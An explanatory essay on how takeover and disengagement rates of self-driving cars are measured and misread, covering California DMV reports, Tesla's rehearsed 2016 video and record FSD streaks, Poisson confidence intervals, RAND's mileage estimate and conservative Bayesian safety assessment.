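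Companies also used their test permits for different purposes. Harris (2017) notes in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that only Waymo and Cruise had large, general-purpose test programs in California in 2016. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Harris that the few miles and many disengagements at other companies suggested that engineers were occasionally borrowing a local car to get data for a specific project.

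Waymo and Cruise, which were at the top of the ranking for 2019 with 13,219 and 12,221 miles per disengagement, also objected to the metric. According to Claims Journal (2020), Waymo said the metric did not distinguish its performance from its competitors'. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, called the reports "woefully inadequate" for most uses beyond those of the DMV. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora, said the quality of the miles is what counts.

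They had a good case, because Cruise did all of its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs. According to *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, Vogt wrote in 2017 that a minute of testing in the city was about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs. He was describing how much Cruise learned, not how often its drivers took over, and he had an obvious interest in making that claim. But Waymo's lead was only 8 percent, and a small difference in roads could account for it. If both companies had run system A from the example and Cruise had driven 50 percent of its miles on highways, Waymo would have needed to drive only 54 percent of its miles on highways to get the same lead.

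Vogt argued that once conditions are complex enough, even an attentive, well-trained person can hardly avoid touching the wheel, according to GM Authority (2020). If so, the people in the car account for part of the higher takeover rate in dense cities, and reweighting by road type would attribute that part to the software.

A California DMV spokesman told reporters in 2020 that the reports were not intended to compare companies, which were testing in different ways, locations and conditions. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) repeats this and notes that the reports exclude simulation, driving on private roads and in other states, and any driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to run a service for the public. Once a company has that permit, its most mature driving may drop out of the figures, leaving the tests of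 new software and unfamiliar areas. Fenwick quotes a radio reporter, Jack Stewart, who imagined a company testing faulty new software near its California headquarters while its commercial service ran smoothly in Arizona.

Still, some of the same companies publicized the metric when it suited them. Waymo (2017) presented a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles as "a marked improvement" in its technology. In 2021, a year after Vogt's criticism, Cruise announced its latest figures in a blog post. Comparing a company with its own past is safer than comparing it with a competitor, because the definition of a disengagement and the safety drivers' instructions may have stayed the same. But Waymo said in 2021 that its vehicles, software and testing environments varied too much for any year's rate to predict real-world performance, which would weaken its 2017 claim.

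Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in automated vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous," because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of their disengagements. His criticism seems fair, since a company that knows where its cars drove could remove much of the objection by publishing its miles by road type.

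California's replacement measures could bring back the mixing problem. One of them counts hard braking, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. If someone divides those events by all the miles a company drove, a company that mostly uses slower streets will look good whether or not its cars brake smoothly. The right denominator would be miles driven on those faster roads.

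### Choosing easy places and hours

Vogt also accused companies, without naming any, of deliberately choosing easy conditions. In a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he wrote that they "carefully curate demo routes," avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians, restrict where passengers can get in and out, and limit the maneuvers the car will attempt. A company could also make conditions easier by testing late at night on dry roads.

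Restricting a test this way can be appropriate. If a robotaxi service will run only at night in dry weather, then dry nights are the right conditions for testing it. The result becomes misleading when someone applies it to a broader service, such as one that also runs at rush hour. A careful company would publish the restrictions next to the figure and report a new figure when it lifts them.

Customers also choose the conditions. An owner who turns on a driver-assistance system only on the highway will record fewer takeovers than one who uses it everywhere. Similarly, a programmer's choice of which tasks to hand over affects the figures for a software agent. A manufacturer that averages over its customers is therefore averaging over a mix of driving conditions that nobody planned. As owners grow more confident, they may try the system in harder places, and the average could get worse even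 while the software improves.

### Tesla's 2016 video

Rehearsal can remove takeovers even from a difficult route. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. A caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car had driven on city streets and a highway with "no human input at all" and had then found a parking spot.

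More than five years later, in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed a Tesla driver, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, testified about how the company had made the video. Claims Journal (2023) reports that the team chose the route in advance and used 3D mapping of it, and that the car was not running technology that Tesla had deployed. Drivers took control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody in it, a test car crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot.

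Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system," not what customers could get in 2016. That is a legitimate purpose for a demonstration, but viewers had no way to know it. The Drive points out that the video's opening text refers to Autopilot only in the present tense. The reported testimony does not show that a person took over during the footage Tesla published. Even if no one did, the rehearsals should change what a viewer concludes from the video.

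Tesla's filing with California gives some idea of what happened off camera. The company reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles during October and November 2016, or one every three miles. Harris found that nearly all happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. Electrek's *Tesla had 4 self-driving Model X prototypes last year* (2017) puts the number of disengagements at 168 and cites a source familiar with the program who said most of the miles were driven to produce the demonstration videos.

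Even at that rate, with the software needing help every few minutes, Tesla could have produced a video with no takeovers. Suppose the route was ten miles long and takeovers came at random, one every three miles on average. The chance of completing the route without one would be about 1 in 27. Driving 550 miles allows 55 attempts, so the team could have expected about two with no takeovers. Rehearsal would improve the odds, because engineers can fix the failures they find along the route. The calculation doesn't show that Tesla kept filming until it got lucky, and some of the miles were probably on other roads.

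The filing also illustrates why takeovers in a given condition should be compared with the miles driven in that condition. Almost all of Tesla's disengagements happened on wet roads, but an article on Consumer Watchdog's website reports that 96 percent of the miles came during three rainy days in October. With so little dry driving for comparison, nobody can tell whether rain affected the disengagement rate.

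Tesla told the state that there had been no accidents or collisions. This is consistent with the crash into the fence, since the reports cover only public roads and the fence was in the company's parking lot. Rehearsals on a private track would also go unreported. For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile automated drive around its headquarters, with no disengagements. That result is little evidence of how the car would have done on a route it had not practiced.

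### Testing robots on unseen ground

In the early 2000s, DARPA's Perception for Off-Road Robotics (PerceptOR) program aimed to develop ground robots that could find their way across rough country, and its tests made rehearsal very difficult. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments run by a group independent of the developers. The teams learned little about the courses in advance, and in blind tests the robots' operators could not see a course until testing was over.

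Keeping operators from seeing the course matters as much as keeping the software's developers away from it. An operator who has walked the course and seen a ditch can send the robot around it with one instruction, and the robot will seem to have navigated almost unaided. Operators who know only what the robot's sensors show can't give that kind of help.

The robots made 296 runs and covered 130 km in 110 hours, an average of about 440 meters per run at little more than 1 km/h. Over the course of the program, emergency stops per kilometer fell by a factor of 22, and data sent to the robots per kilometer fell by a factor of 46. The drop in data probably means that people were giving the robots much less guidance, although better compression could account for part of it.

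By the end of the PerceptOR program, its most reliable robot typically covered 90 percent of the distance autonomously in desert terrain, at 66 centimeters per second (2.4 km/h). Navlab 5, a minivan, had a higher figure of 98.2 percent for its 1995 highway trip, but its researchers had chosen the route and worked the pedals themselves. The PerceptOR robot had no lane to follow, and its figure is much better evidence of what it could do on similar ground that it had never seen.

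PerceptOR's headline results still involve some selection. The 90 percent figure is for the best system in one kind of terrain, but the program used "diverse test courses throughout the USA," according to a Carnegie Mellon team's paper, *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments*. A buyer who wanted a robot for forests would need the forest result. The 22-fold fall in emergency stops has the same weakness as any trend measured on changing courses, because easier courses late in the program would also have reduced the stops. An independent tester has less reason than a developer to make the later courses easier.

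### Dropped runs and favorable periods

A company can also test in representative conditions and then leave out the runs that went badly. Suppose it makes 20 runs of 50 miles and has ten takeovers, six of them in two runs when a sensor was dirty. The rate over all 20 runs is one takeover every 100 miles. Without those two runs, it is four takeovers in 900 miles, or one every 225 miles. Whether the exclusion is sensible depends on what the figure is for, as with the two rides that the Munich researchers set aside.

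People may look harder for reasons to exclude a bad run than a good one. If they exclude a run with many takeovers because a sensor was dirty, probably nobody will check whether the sensor was also dirty during a run with no takeovers. A company can prevent this by writing down its reasons for excluding runs before testing begins, applying them to every run, and publishing the result with and without the exclusions. It should also count the tests it canceled, since canceling whenever heavy rain is forecast keeps bad runs out of the results without any exclusions.

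The choice of period also affects the result. In the blog post that Crowe quotes, Cruise reported one disengagement every 28,520 miles for all of 2020, one every 60,000-plus miles for the second half, and none in the last three months. Because Cruise published all three figures, readers could see that the best one covered the shortest period. It was also the most recent, so it may have been the best guide to the current software. That justification would not apply to a company that published only its best quarter, regardless of when it fell.

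### Record runs

The longest run without a takeover is the most selective figure, because it leaves out every attempt but one. Tesla's customer story *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (March 2026) describes how David Moss, an owner whose later 25,000-mile streak set a record, drove from California to South Carolina using FSD without a takeover. It presents the trip as a demonstration of the system's "reliability, capability and ease."

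How impressive this is depends on how many people tried. If takeovers happen independently and at a constant average rate, then

chance of no takeovers = e^(−distance ÷ average miles per takeover)

where e is about 2.718. Teslarati gives the length of the trip as 2,732 miles. At an average of one takeover every 2,000 miles, about a quarter of all attempts would succeed. At one every 500 miles, about 1 in 240 would, so a few hundred attempts would probably be enough to produce a success. Tesla's story doesn't mention how many other owners had set out and failed.

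The same formula applies to the 25,000-mile streak. At one takeover every 2,000 miles, a driver would average 12.5 takeovers over that distance, and the chance of having none is e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. With enough drivers, luck could still produce such a streak. Asianet Newsable reports that Tesla had nearly 1.1 million paid FSD customers by early 2026. If a million drivers each covered 25,000 miles, about four would finish without a takeover on average. The table shows how strongly that number depends on the assumed rate.

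| Average miles per takeover | Chance of 25,000 clean miles | Expected number among a million drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 72 billion | 0.00001 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 268,000 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 240 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 150 | 6,700 |

The calculation assumes that every driver has the same takeover rate, that the rate stays constant, that one takeover doesn't make another more or less likely, and that each driver covers exactly one 25,000-mile stretch. The last assumption overstates the distance driven, since a million such stretches would be 25 billion miles and owners had driven about 8 billion miles with FSD by February 2026. Dividing those 8 billion miles into 25,000-mile stretches gives 320,000, of which about one would be expected to have no takeovers. Letting a streak begin after any takeover would add chances, but many owners haven't driven far enough to complete one.

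Differences between owners change the result even more. Suppose 99 percent of a million owners average 1,000 miles per takeover, while the other 1 percent have easy routes and average 5,000. The average for the whole group is barely above 1,000 miles, and if every owner had that average, nobody would be expected to drive 25,000 miles without a takeover. Yet about 67 of the 10,000 owners with easy routes would do so. The record would then be good evidence about easy routes but almost no evidence about the typical owner's drive.

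Moss probably had a lower takeover rate than the typical owner's one every 2,000 miles. If the takeover that ended the earlier 12,961-mile streak was the only one, Moss drove nearly 38,000 miles with a single takeover. A driver with the typical rate would have about a 1 in 9 million chance of doing that well by luck, so even a million such drivers would probably not include one who did. Moss's lower rate could have come from the software version, the roads, or a willingness to let small errors pass to protect the streak.

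Careful planning may also have helped. According to DIY Wrap Club, a vendor's admiring blog and so a weak source, during the earlier streak Moss avoided places known to force a takeover, such as border checkpoints, and drove extra miles rather than risk resetting the streak. If the account is accurate, the detours removed likely takeovers and also lengthened the streak.

Tesla could publish figures that are much more useful than a record streak. Its cars already log takeovers and miles driven with the system, so the company could publish the takeover rate per mile for all owners, separately for highways and city streets. It could also publish how many streaks without a takeover ended before 100, 1,000 and 10,000 miles.

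### Fixed courses and random trips

All of these selection problems shrink if someone other than the company chooses the test. Pete Kelly, managing director of the research firm LMC Automotive, told Claims Journal in 2020 that the problem with California's figures "comes down to standardization." Vogt wanted an "apples-to-apples" comparison of automated cars and human drivers in the same environment. An independent tester could provide one by sending every company's car around the same course at the same times of day and counting every run.

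A fixed course makes companies easy to compare and lets a tester include rare situations, such as a stopped fire truck. But developers will learn the course. Suppose it is 100 miles long and a car fails at the same five places on every lap, an average of one takeover every 20 miles. Engineers could fix those five places, perhaps by correcting the map. The car would then complete the course without help but still fail every 20 miles on similar roads elsewhere. This could happen without any cheating, since most of an engineer's work is fixing observed failures. In Munich, a fix that worked only on the segment where the van kept getting stuck behind stationary vehicles would have removed a fifth of its takeovers.

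The tester can check whether the company tuned the car to the course by running it on a second course of similar difficulty that the company hasn't seen. If the car needs far more help there, its score on the first course came largely from tuning. PerceptOR tested on unseen ground from the start, but a course is unseen only the first time it is used, and finding new ones of equal difficulty takes money and judgment.

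A tester who draws trips at random doesn't have to design a course. The tester would list the trips customers are expected to make, weight each by its expected frequency, and draw a few hundred after the company has finalized its software. The car would attempt each trip at the hour drawn, and a canceled or abandoned trip would count as a failure unless a rule written beforehand excused it. The company could not rehearse the particular trips, but it could legitimately prepare for the whole area. A robotaxi service already comes fairly close to this because passengers choose the destinations, but the company still decides where and when it operates and which trips to decline.

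Most random trips are uneventful, so a few hundred may include no fire trucks or flooded streets. One company may also get trips with more roadworks than another, though giving every company the same trips on the same days would reduce this difference. To cover rare situations, a tester would still need a course that includes them on purpose. The tester should report results from that course separately, because they are a poor guide to how often a car will need help on an ordinary day.

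## How much evidence a takeover rate carries

The result of even a well-chosen test depends partly on luck. If the Munich team had repeated its four-day test with the same van on the same route, it would probably not have counted exactly 30 takeovers again.

The usual way to estimate how much such a count could vary is the Poisson model, which describes how often a rare event happens over a given distance. The model assumes that the event is equally likely in every mile (a constant rate) and that one event doesn't make another more or less likely (independence). If μ is the average number of events over that distance, then

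chance of exactly k events = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With k = 0, this reduces to e^(−μ), the formula for record runs without a takeover.

After a test, the analyst knows k and wants to estimate μ. The standard method rules out values of μ that would make the observed count surprising. If the true average were 20.2, a test would produce 30 or more events only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 42.8, a test would produce 30 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. The exact 95 percent interval for 30 events is therefore about 20 to 43. Over the 236 km in Munich, that is one takeover every 5.5 to 11.7 km; the measured figure was 7.9 km.

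| Events counted | 95 percent interval for the average | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 267 to 336 | 1.3 |

The relative precision of a takeover rate depends on the number of events, not the number of miles. BMW's one disengagement in 638 miles in 2016 is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every 115 miles to one every 25,000. Mercedes-Benz drove about as far that year but had 336 disengagements, which puts its rate between one every 1.8 miles and one every 2.2. As a system improves, a company has to drive it farther to measure its takeover rate with the same relative precision.

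### Zero events

A test with no events doesn't show that the rate is zero. At a rate of r events per mile, the chance of getting through n miles without one is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 percent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. At any higher rate, such a clean record would have been less than 5 percent likely. So after n miles without an event,

95 percent upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ n

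For example, Tesla's 12-mile drive in 2019 without a disengagement is consistent with a rate as high as one every four miles. (The limit is one-sided. The two-sided method in the table would give 3.7 ÷ n.)

A million miles without an event doesn't show that events happen less than once every million miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proves a lemma that explains why. If an event has a small probability p in each trial, there is at least a 14 percent chance that it won't happen in 1/p trials. For very rare events, the chance is close to 37 percent. The paper then estimates that it would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours. At the paper's assumed speed of 30 miles per hour, that is a billion hours of driving, or 1/p, which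 is too few according to the lemma. The 3 ÷ n rule gives 90 billion miles.

On Tesla's earnings call of July 22, 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI software, said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities and two states with "zero notable incidents" (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). "Unsupervised" means without a safety monitor in the car. These miles were about 15 percent of the 2.5 million that paying customers had traveled in the service, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*.

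Dividing 380,000 by 3 gives about 127,000, so the true rate could be as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles, or far lower. Whether one every 127,000 miles would be good or bad depends on what Tesla considers notable, which Elluswamy did not define.

### What "notable" leaves out

Elluswamy added that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary," according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. So there may have been some collisions that Tesla did not count as notable.

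The federal government uses a much broader definition. It requires companies to report any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property, and Waymo reported 797 such crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Most were probably minor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurance industry research body, reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and estimated that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

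Mixing these definitions can make a company look much worse than it is. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles for Tesla's Austin fleet in the second half of 2025, when it still had safety monitors, or one every 55,000 miles. The article compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. But Tesla's count uses the broad federal definition. If 22 percent of its crashes were serious enough for a person to report, Tesla had about two such crashes, or one every 250,000 miles.

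Two events in 500,000 miles, or one every 250,000, would be almost exactly the human rate in the IIHS study, which TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives as 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000. But two events are too few to show that the rates are equal, because they are consistent with any rate from one every 69,000 miles to one every two million.

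If "notable" means a crash that a person would report to the police, human drivers at the IIHS rate would average about 1.5 such crashes in 380,000 miles and would have none about 21 percent of the time. Tesla's record of no notable crashes is therefore encouraging, but cars no safer than human drivers could easily have produced it. Tesla would need about 740,000 miles without such a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars did better. The IIHS rate is only a rough guide, because the study and Tesla's unsupervised service overlap only in Austin.

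The human count also has to exclude any crashes that Tesla excludes. Human drivers get hit while waiting at red lights too, and the IIHS rate includes crashes that someone else caused. Excluding collisions with a stationary robotaxi isn't always fair, because a robotaxi that brakes for no reason may have stopped by the time the driver behind hits it.

Some cases are hard to classify under any informal definition. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* (2026) describes a January crash in which a remote worker took control of a stopped Tesla and drove it into a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. A monitor was on board, so the miles don't belong in the 380,000, but the same thing could happen in an empty car. In September a Tesla hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger reported seeking medical care.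 According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the federal filing lists it as a minor injury with hospitalization. Tesla and a critic might reasonably disagree about whether to call that a road defect or a notable crash. They would not need to argue about it if Tesla had published its definition in July.

Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla had passed one million unsupervised miles by September 3, and MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports almost two million in October. Two million miles with no notable incidents would lower the limit to one incident every 667,000 miles, but the July statement covers only the first 380,000 miles. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed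 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it wasn't clear whether these included supervised driving. If they did, the total can't be used to calculate an unsupervised incident rate.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Deaths are much easier to define than notable incidents, but they are also much rarer. In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American research organization, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers by this measure. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they used the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked for 95 percent confidence. If p is the chance of a death in one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

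n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The 3 ÷ n rule gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would average about 1.5 deaths over that distance and would pass this test only 22 percent of the time. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. So 275 million miles is the minimum, and it is enough only for a fleet that is lucky or extremely safe.

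Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. Counting crashes fits the model better, because deaths in the same crash are not independent events, but it changes the result by only 6 percent.

RAND also calculated that, if some deaths occurred along the way, a fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was 20 percent better than human drivers. Over that distance, the human rate implies about 54 deaths and the better fleet's rate about 43. A count that averages 43 typically varies by about √43, or 6.6, and the gap of 11 is about 1.645 times that, the usual threshold for 95 percent confidence in one direction. Even then, the better fleet would pass this test only about half the time, because its count would be above 43 about as often as below.

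*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes estimates like this one for using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection would matter a great deal with two or three deaths, but it matters little with 43, where the Gaussian upper limit is about 54 and the exact Poisson limit is about 55.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, very close to RAND's figure. Yet Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo didn't have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. At the national human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and a count of three has an interval from 0.6 to 8.8. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as about 0.42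 injury crashes per million kilometers. That is roughly 180 crashes, with an uncertainty of about 15 percent either way. Waymo's human benchmark is 2.34 per million kilometers, so chance can't explain the gap, though differences in how the two rates were estimated could account for some of it.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. RAND's hundred cars would have to run the same software for more than 12 years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if engineers change a single line of the planning code, testing must start again, since nobody can know whether the change introduced a new kind of failure. Applied literally, this rule would make it almost impossible to gather evidence about software that a company still maintains.

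Takeovers that share a cause, such as one faulty camera or one badly designed junction, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 30 takeovers came in ten groups of three, each group with a single cause, the analyst has only ten independent events, with an interval of 4.8 to 18.4. Multiplying by three gives 14 to 55 takeovers, much wider than the 20 to 43 for 30 independent takeovers. The Munich interval is probably too narrow, because six of the takeovers there happened behind stationary vehicles on one segment of the route.

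Routes change too. Tesla launched unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, the month of its statement, according to a shareholder update quoted in EVwire's *Tesla Q2 2026 earnings results* (2026). Most of the 380,000 miles were therefore probably in Texas. If 6,000 of them were in Tampa, a clean record there would still be consistent with a rate as high as one notable incident every 2,000 miles. Tesla hasn't published the miles for each city, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. It also plans to add faster roads, 24-hour service and more kinds of weather, which would make the earlier miles a weaker guide to later ones.

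### A changing rate in California

Statisticians can estimate how the rate changes over time instead of assuming it is constant. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* for the four companies that tested most in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The state had just begun publishing the date of each disengagement instead of monthly totals.

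Their recurrent-event model treats each car's disengagements as a series of events. A car's expected number of disengagements on a given day is the miles it drove multiplied by the company's disengagement rate that day. The researchers fitted several standard curves to the rate, and a more flexible one that could bend wherever needed to fit the data. Because the state published mileage only by month, they assumed that each car drove the same distance every day of the month.

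| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles at the start | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | about 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | about 0.2 | about 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

Pony AI probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Its disengagement rate appears to have fallen about a hundredfold, but all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars, which drove only about 10 miles a day. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the curve many times, giving each car a random weight each time. Pony AI's curve varied widely depending on how much weight those two cars received.

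Zoox's rate stayed roughly constant, and the more complicated model gives a 95 percent interval of 0.46 to 0.77 per thousand miles. A simple Poisson calculation for 58 events gives 0.45 to 0.77, so the more complicated model adds little when the rate doesn't change.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars had persistently higher rates than others at the same company, and found little sign of it. This is some evidence against clustering by vehicle, but the test was probably weak. Cruise averaged only one disengagement for every two cars, too few to distinguish cars with higher underlying rates from cars that had more disengagements by chance. The model could also fit the high rate of Pony AI's two cars as an effect of the early period rather than of the cars themselves.

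The researchers interpret a falling takeover rate as a sign that the technology is improving. Their data did not include road type or speed, so they could not rule out a shift toward easier driving.

### Why a falling trend cannot support a safety claim

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, think that forecasting by extending a curve fitted to past data is useful for planning but dangerous for judging safety. A manager could use such a forecast to decide how much more testing to schedule. Some of these researchers had earlier fitted similar curves to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and improved the forecasts by correcting for past errors.

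One of their objections is that disengagements are a poor measure of hazards, because drivers take over unnecessarily and miss real dangers, and their attention changes as the software improves. Their other objection, which would apply even to a perfect record of hazards, is that a falling trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. A safety decision needs a forecast for the latest version, but the trend comes entirely from earlier ones.

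Suppose a company's takeover rate has halved with each of the last five updates, and the trend predicts one takeover every 20,000 miles for the sixth. If a bug in the sixth makes the true rate one every 2,000 miles, the forecast stays the same until the company records takeovers with that update. A company with a large fleet would discover the higher rate within a day. But if the bug raised the rate of deaths to ten times that of human drivers, the fleet would drive about 9 million miles on average before the first death.

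The researchers say that extrapolating the trend might support a safety claim if someone could show that every update makes the system safer. They suspect this may be infeasible for machine-learning software, though restrictions on its training might help. More modestly, they say the trend could help set the initial belief in a Bayesian calculation if someone first corrects the logs for unnecessary takeovers and missed hazards.

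### Starting from a cautious belief

A Bayesian calculation begins with a degree of belief, called a prior, and updates it with test results. This lets an assessor take account of simulations or a well-verified emergency braking system as well as road miles. But the usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has beliefs that detailed, so the assessor has to invent some of the details. When a test has few or no failures, those invented details can determine the result.

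Zhao and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference that requires much less evidence. In their main example, the assessor wants 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

1. The assessor states the engineers' goal, here a death rate 100 times lower than the human one.
2. The assessor states how confident they are, before road testing, that the car meets this goal. In the example it is 90 percent.
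3. The assessor sets a floor for the rate, because even a car with perfect software can have a tire fail.
4. The mathematics finds the prior that fits these statements and gives the least support to the claim. If there are no deaths, this prior puts the 90 percent exactly at the goal and the remaining 10 percent just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect.
5. The assessor updates this worst-case prior with the miles driven.

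A car at the goal has about a 99 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the human rate has about a 47 percent chance. Multiplying these chances by the assessor's starting beliefs gives 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047. The first product is 95 percent of the total, so the assessor can accept the claim after 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

Most of that confidence was assumed at the start. With an initial confidence of 10 percent instead of 90, the car would need 476 million miles. At 50 percent it would need about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and at 95 percent it would need none. The method prevents an assessor from hiding optimistic assumptions in the shape of the prior, but it can't show that the 90 percent is justified. The researchers suggest basing that number on how often similar verified systems have proved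 free of safety faults, but self-driving cars don't have much of a record yet.

The advantage also disappears if people die. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles, but the conservative method requires about 79 billion after 43 deaths. A car that met the engineers' goal would average about half a death in 5 billion miles, so 43 deaths contradict the assessor's starting belief.

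The same method works for more common failures, such as takeovers. Suppose the claim is that takeovers happen less than once every 1,000 miles, and the assessor is already 90 percent confident that they happen no more than once every 10,000. About 830 miles without a takeover are then enough to support the claim, compared with 3,000 under the 3 ÷ n rule.

Zhao and colleagues then consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and moves to another that seems no more dangerous, and perhaps easier. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe there, the old miles count in full and the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as it drove in the first city.

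This last result arises because the assessor was 90 percent confident that the car met the engineers' goal in the first city, but has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse in the second. It looks absurd because the car now has a good record and a probably easier environment. More miles in the first city help only up to a point, because an extremely long clean record there starts to favor the possibility that the car is exceptionally safe in that city for reasons that don't apply in the other.

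The calculation is the same for a software update, with the old version in place of the first city. It means an assessor doesn't have to start again after every change to the code, but one who is 99 percent sure that an update is no worse would still want 19 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet could drive that far in about five weeks, provided the software wasn't updated again in that time.

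## Whether fewer takeovers mean less harm

A company's takeover rate would be a poor guide to safety if takeovers were only weakly related to crashes, even if the company had measured the rate precisely over millions of miles.

In a supervised test, companies with more takeovers could have either more crashes or fewer. They should have more if companies differ mainly in how many hazards their software creates, and fewer if companies differ mainly in how alert their safety drivers are, because alert drivers catch more of the hazards. Once the driver is removed, every hazard the driver would have caught goes uncorrected, so a takeover rate that had no connection with crashes during testing could still predict crashes afterward.

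### Collisions and disengagements in California

Much of the research comes from California, where companies had to report collisions as well as disengagements. Dixit and colleagues used the first reports, from September 2014 to November 2015, and found a correlation of 0.73 between a company's monthly automated miles and collisions. The correlation was 0.98 with running totals, which tend to inflate correlations. The data included only ten collisions, nine of them Google's. The result supports using miles as the measure of exposure, but it doesn't test whether cars that need more takeovers per mile also crash more per mile.

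*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) examines 26 collisions individually, up to March 2017. The car was in automated mode in 16 of them, the driver had just taken over in six, and a person was already driving in the other four. The system had not shut itself off in any of the 26. The automated car was not at fault in 22. About 62 percent were rear-end collisions, and in almost all of these another vehicle hit the automated one from behind.

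A takeover rate is unlikely to predict collisions like these, because a safety driver waiting at a red light has no reason to take over before someone hits the car from behind. But legal fault may understate the software's part. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype that signaled a right turn, stopped, and then crept forward so that its sensors could see the cross traffic. The driver behind thought the car was completing its turn, moved forward and hit it. That driver was legally responsible, but the researchers think the automated car bore a significant share of the responsibility.

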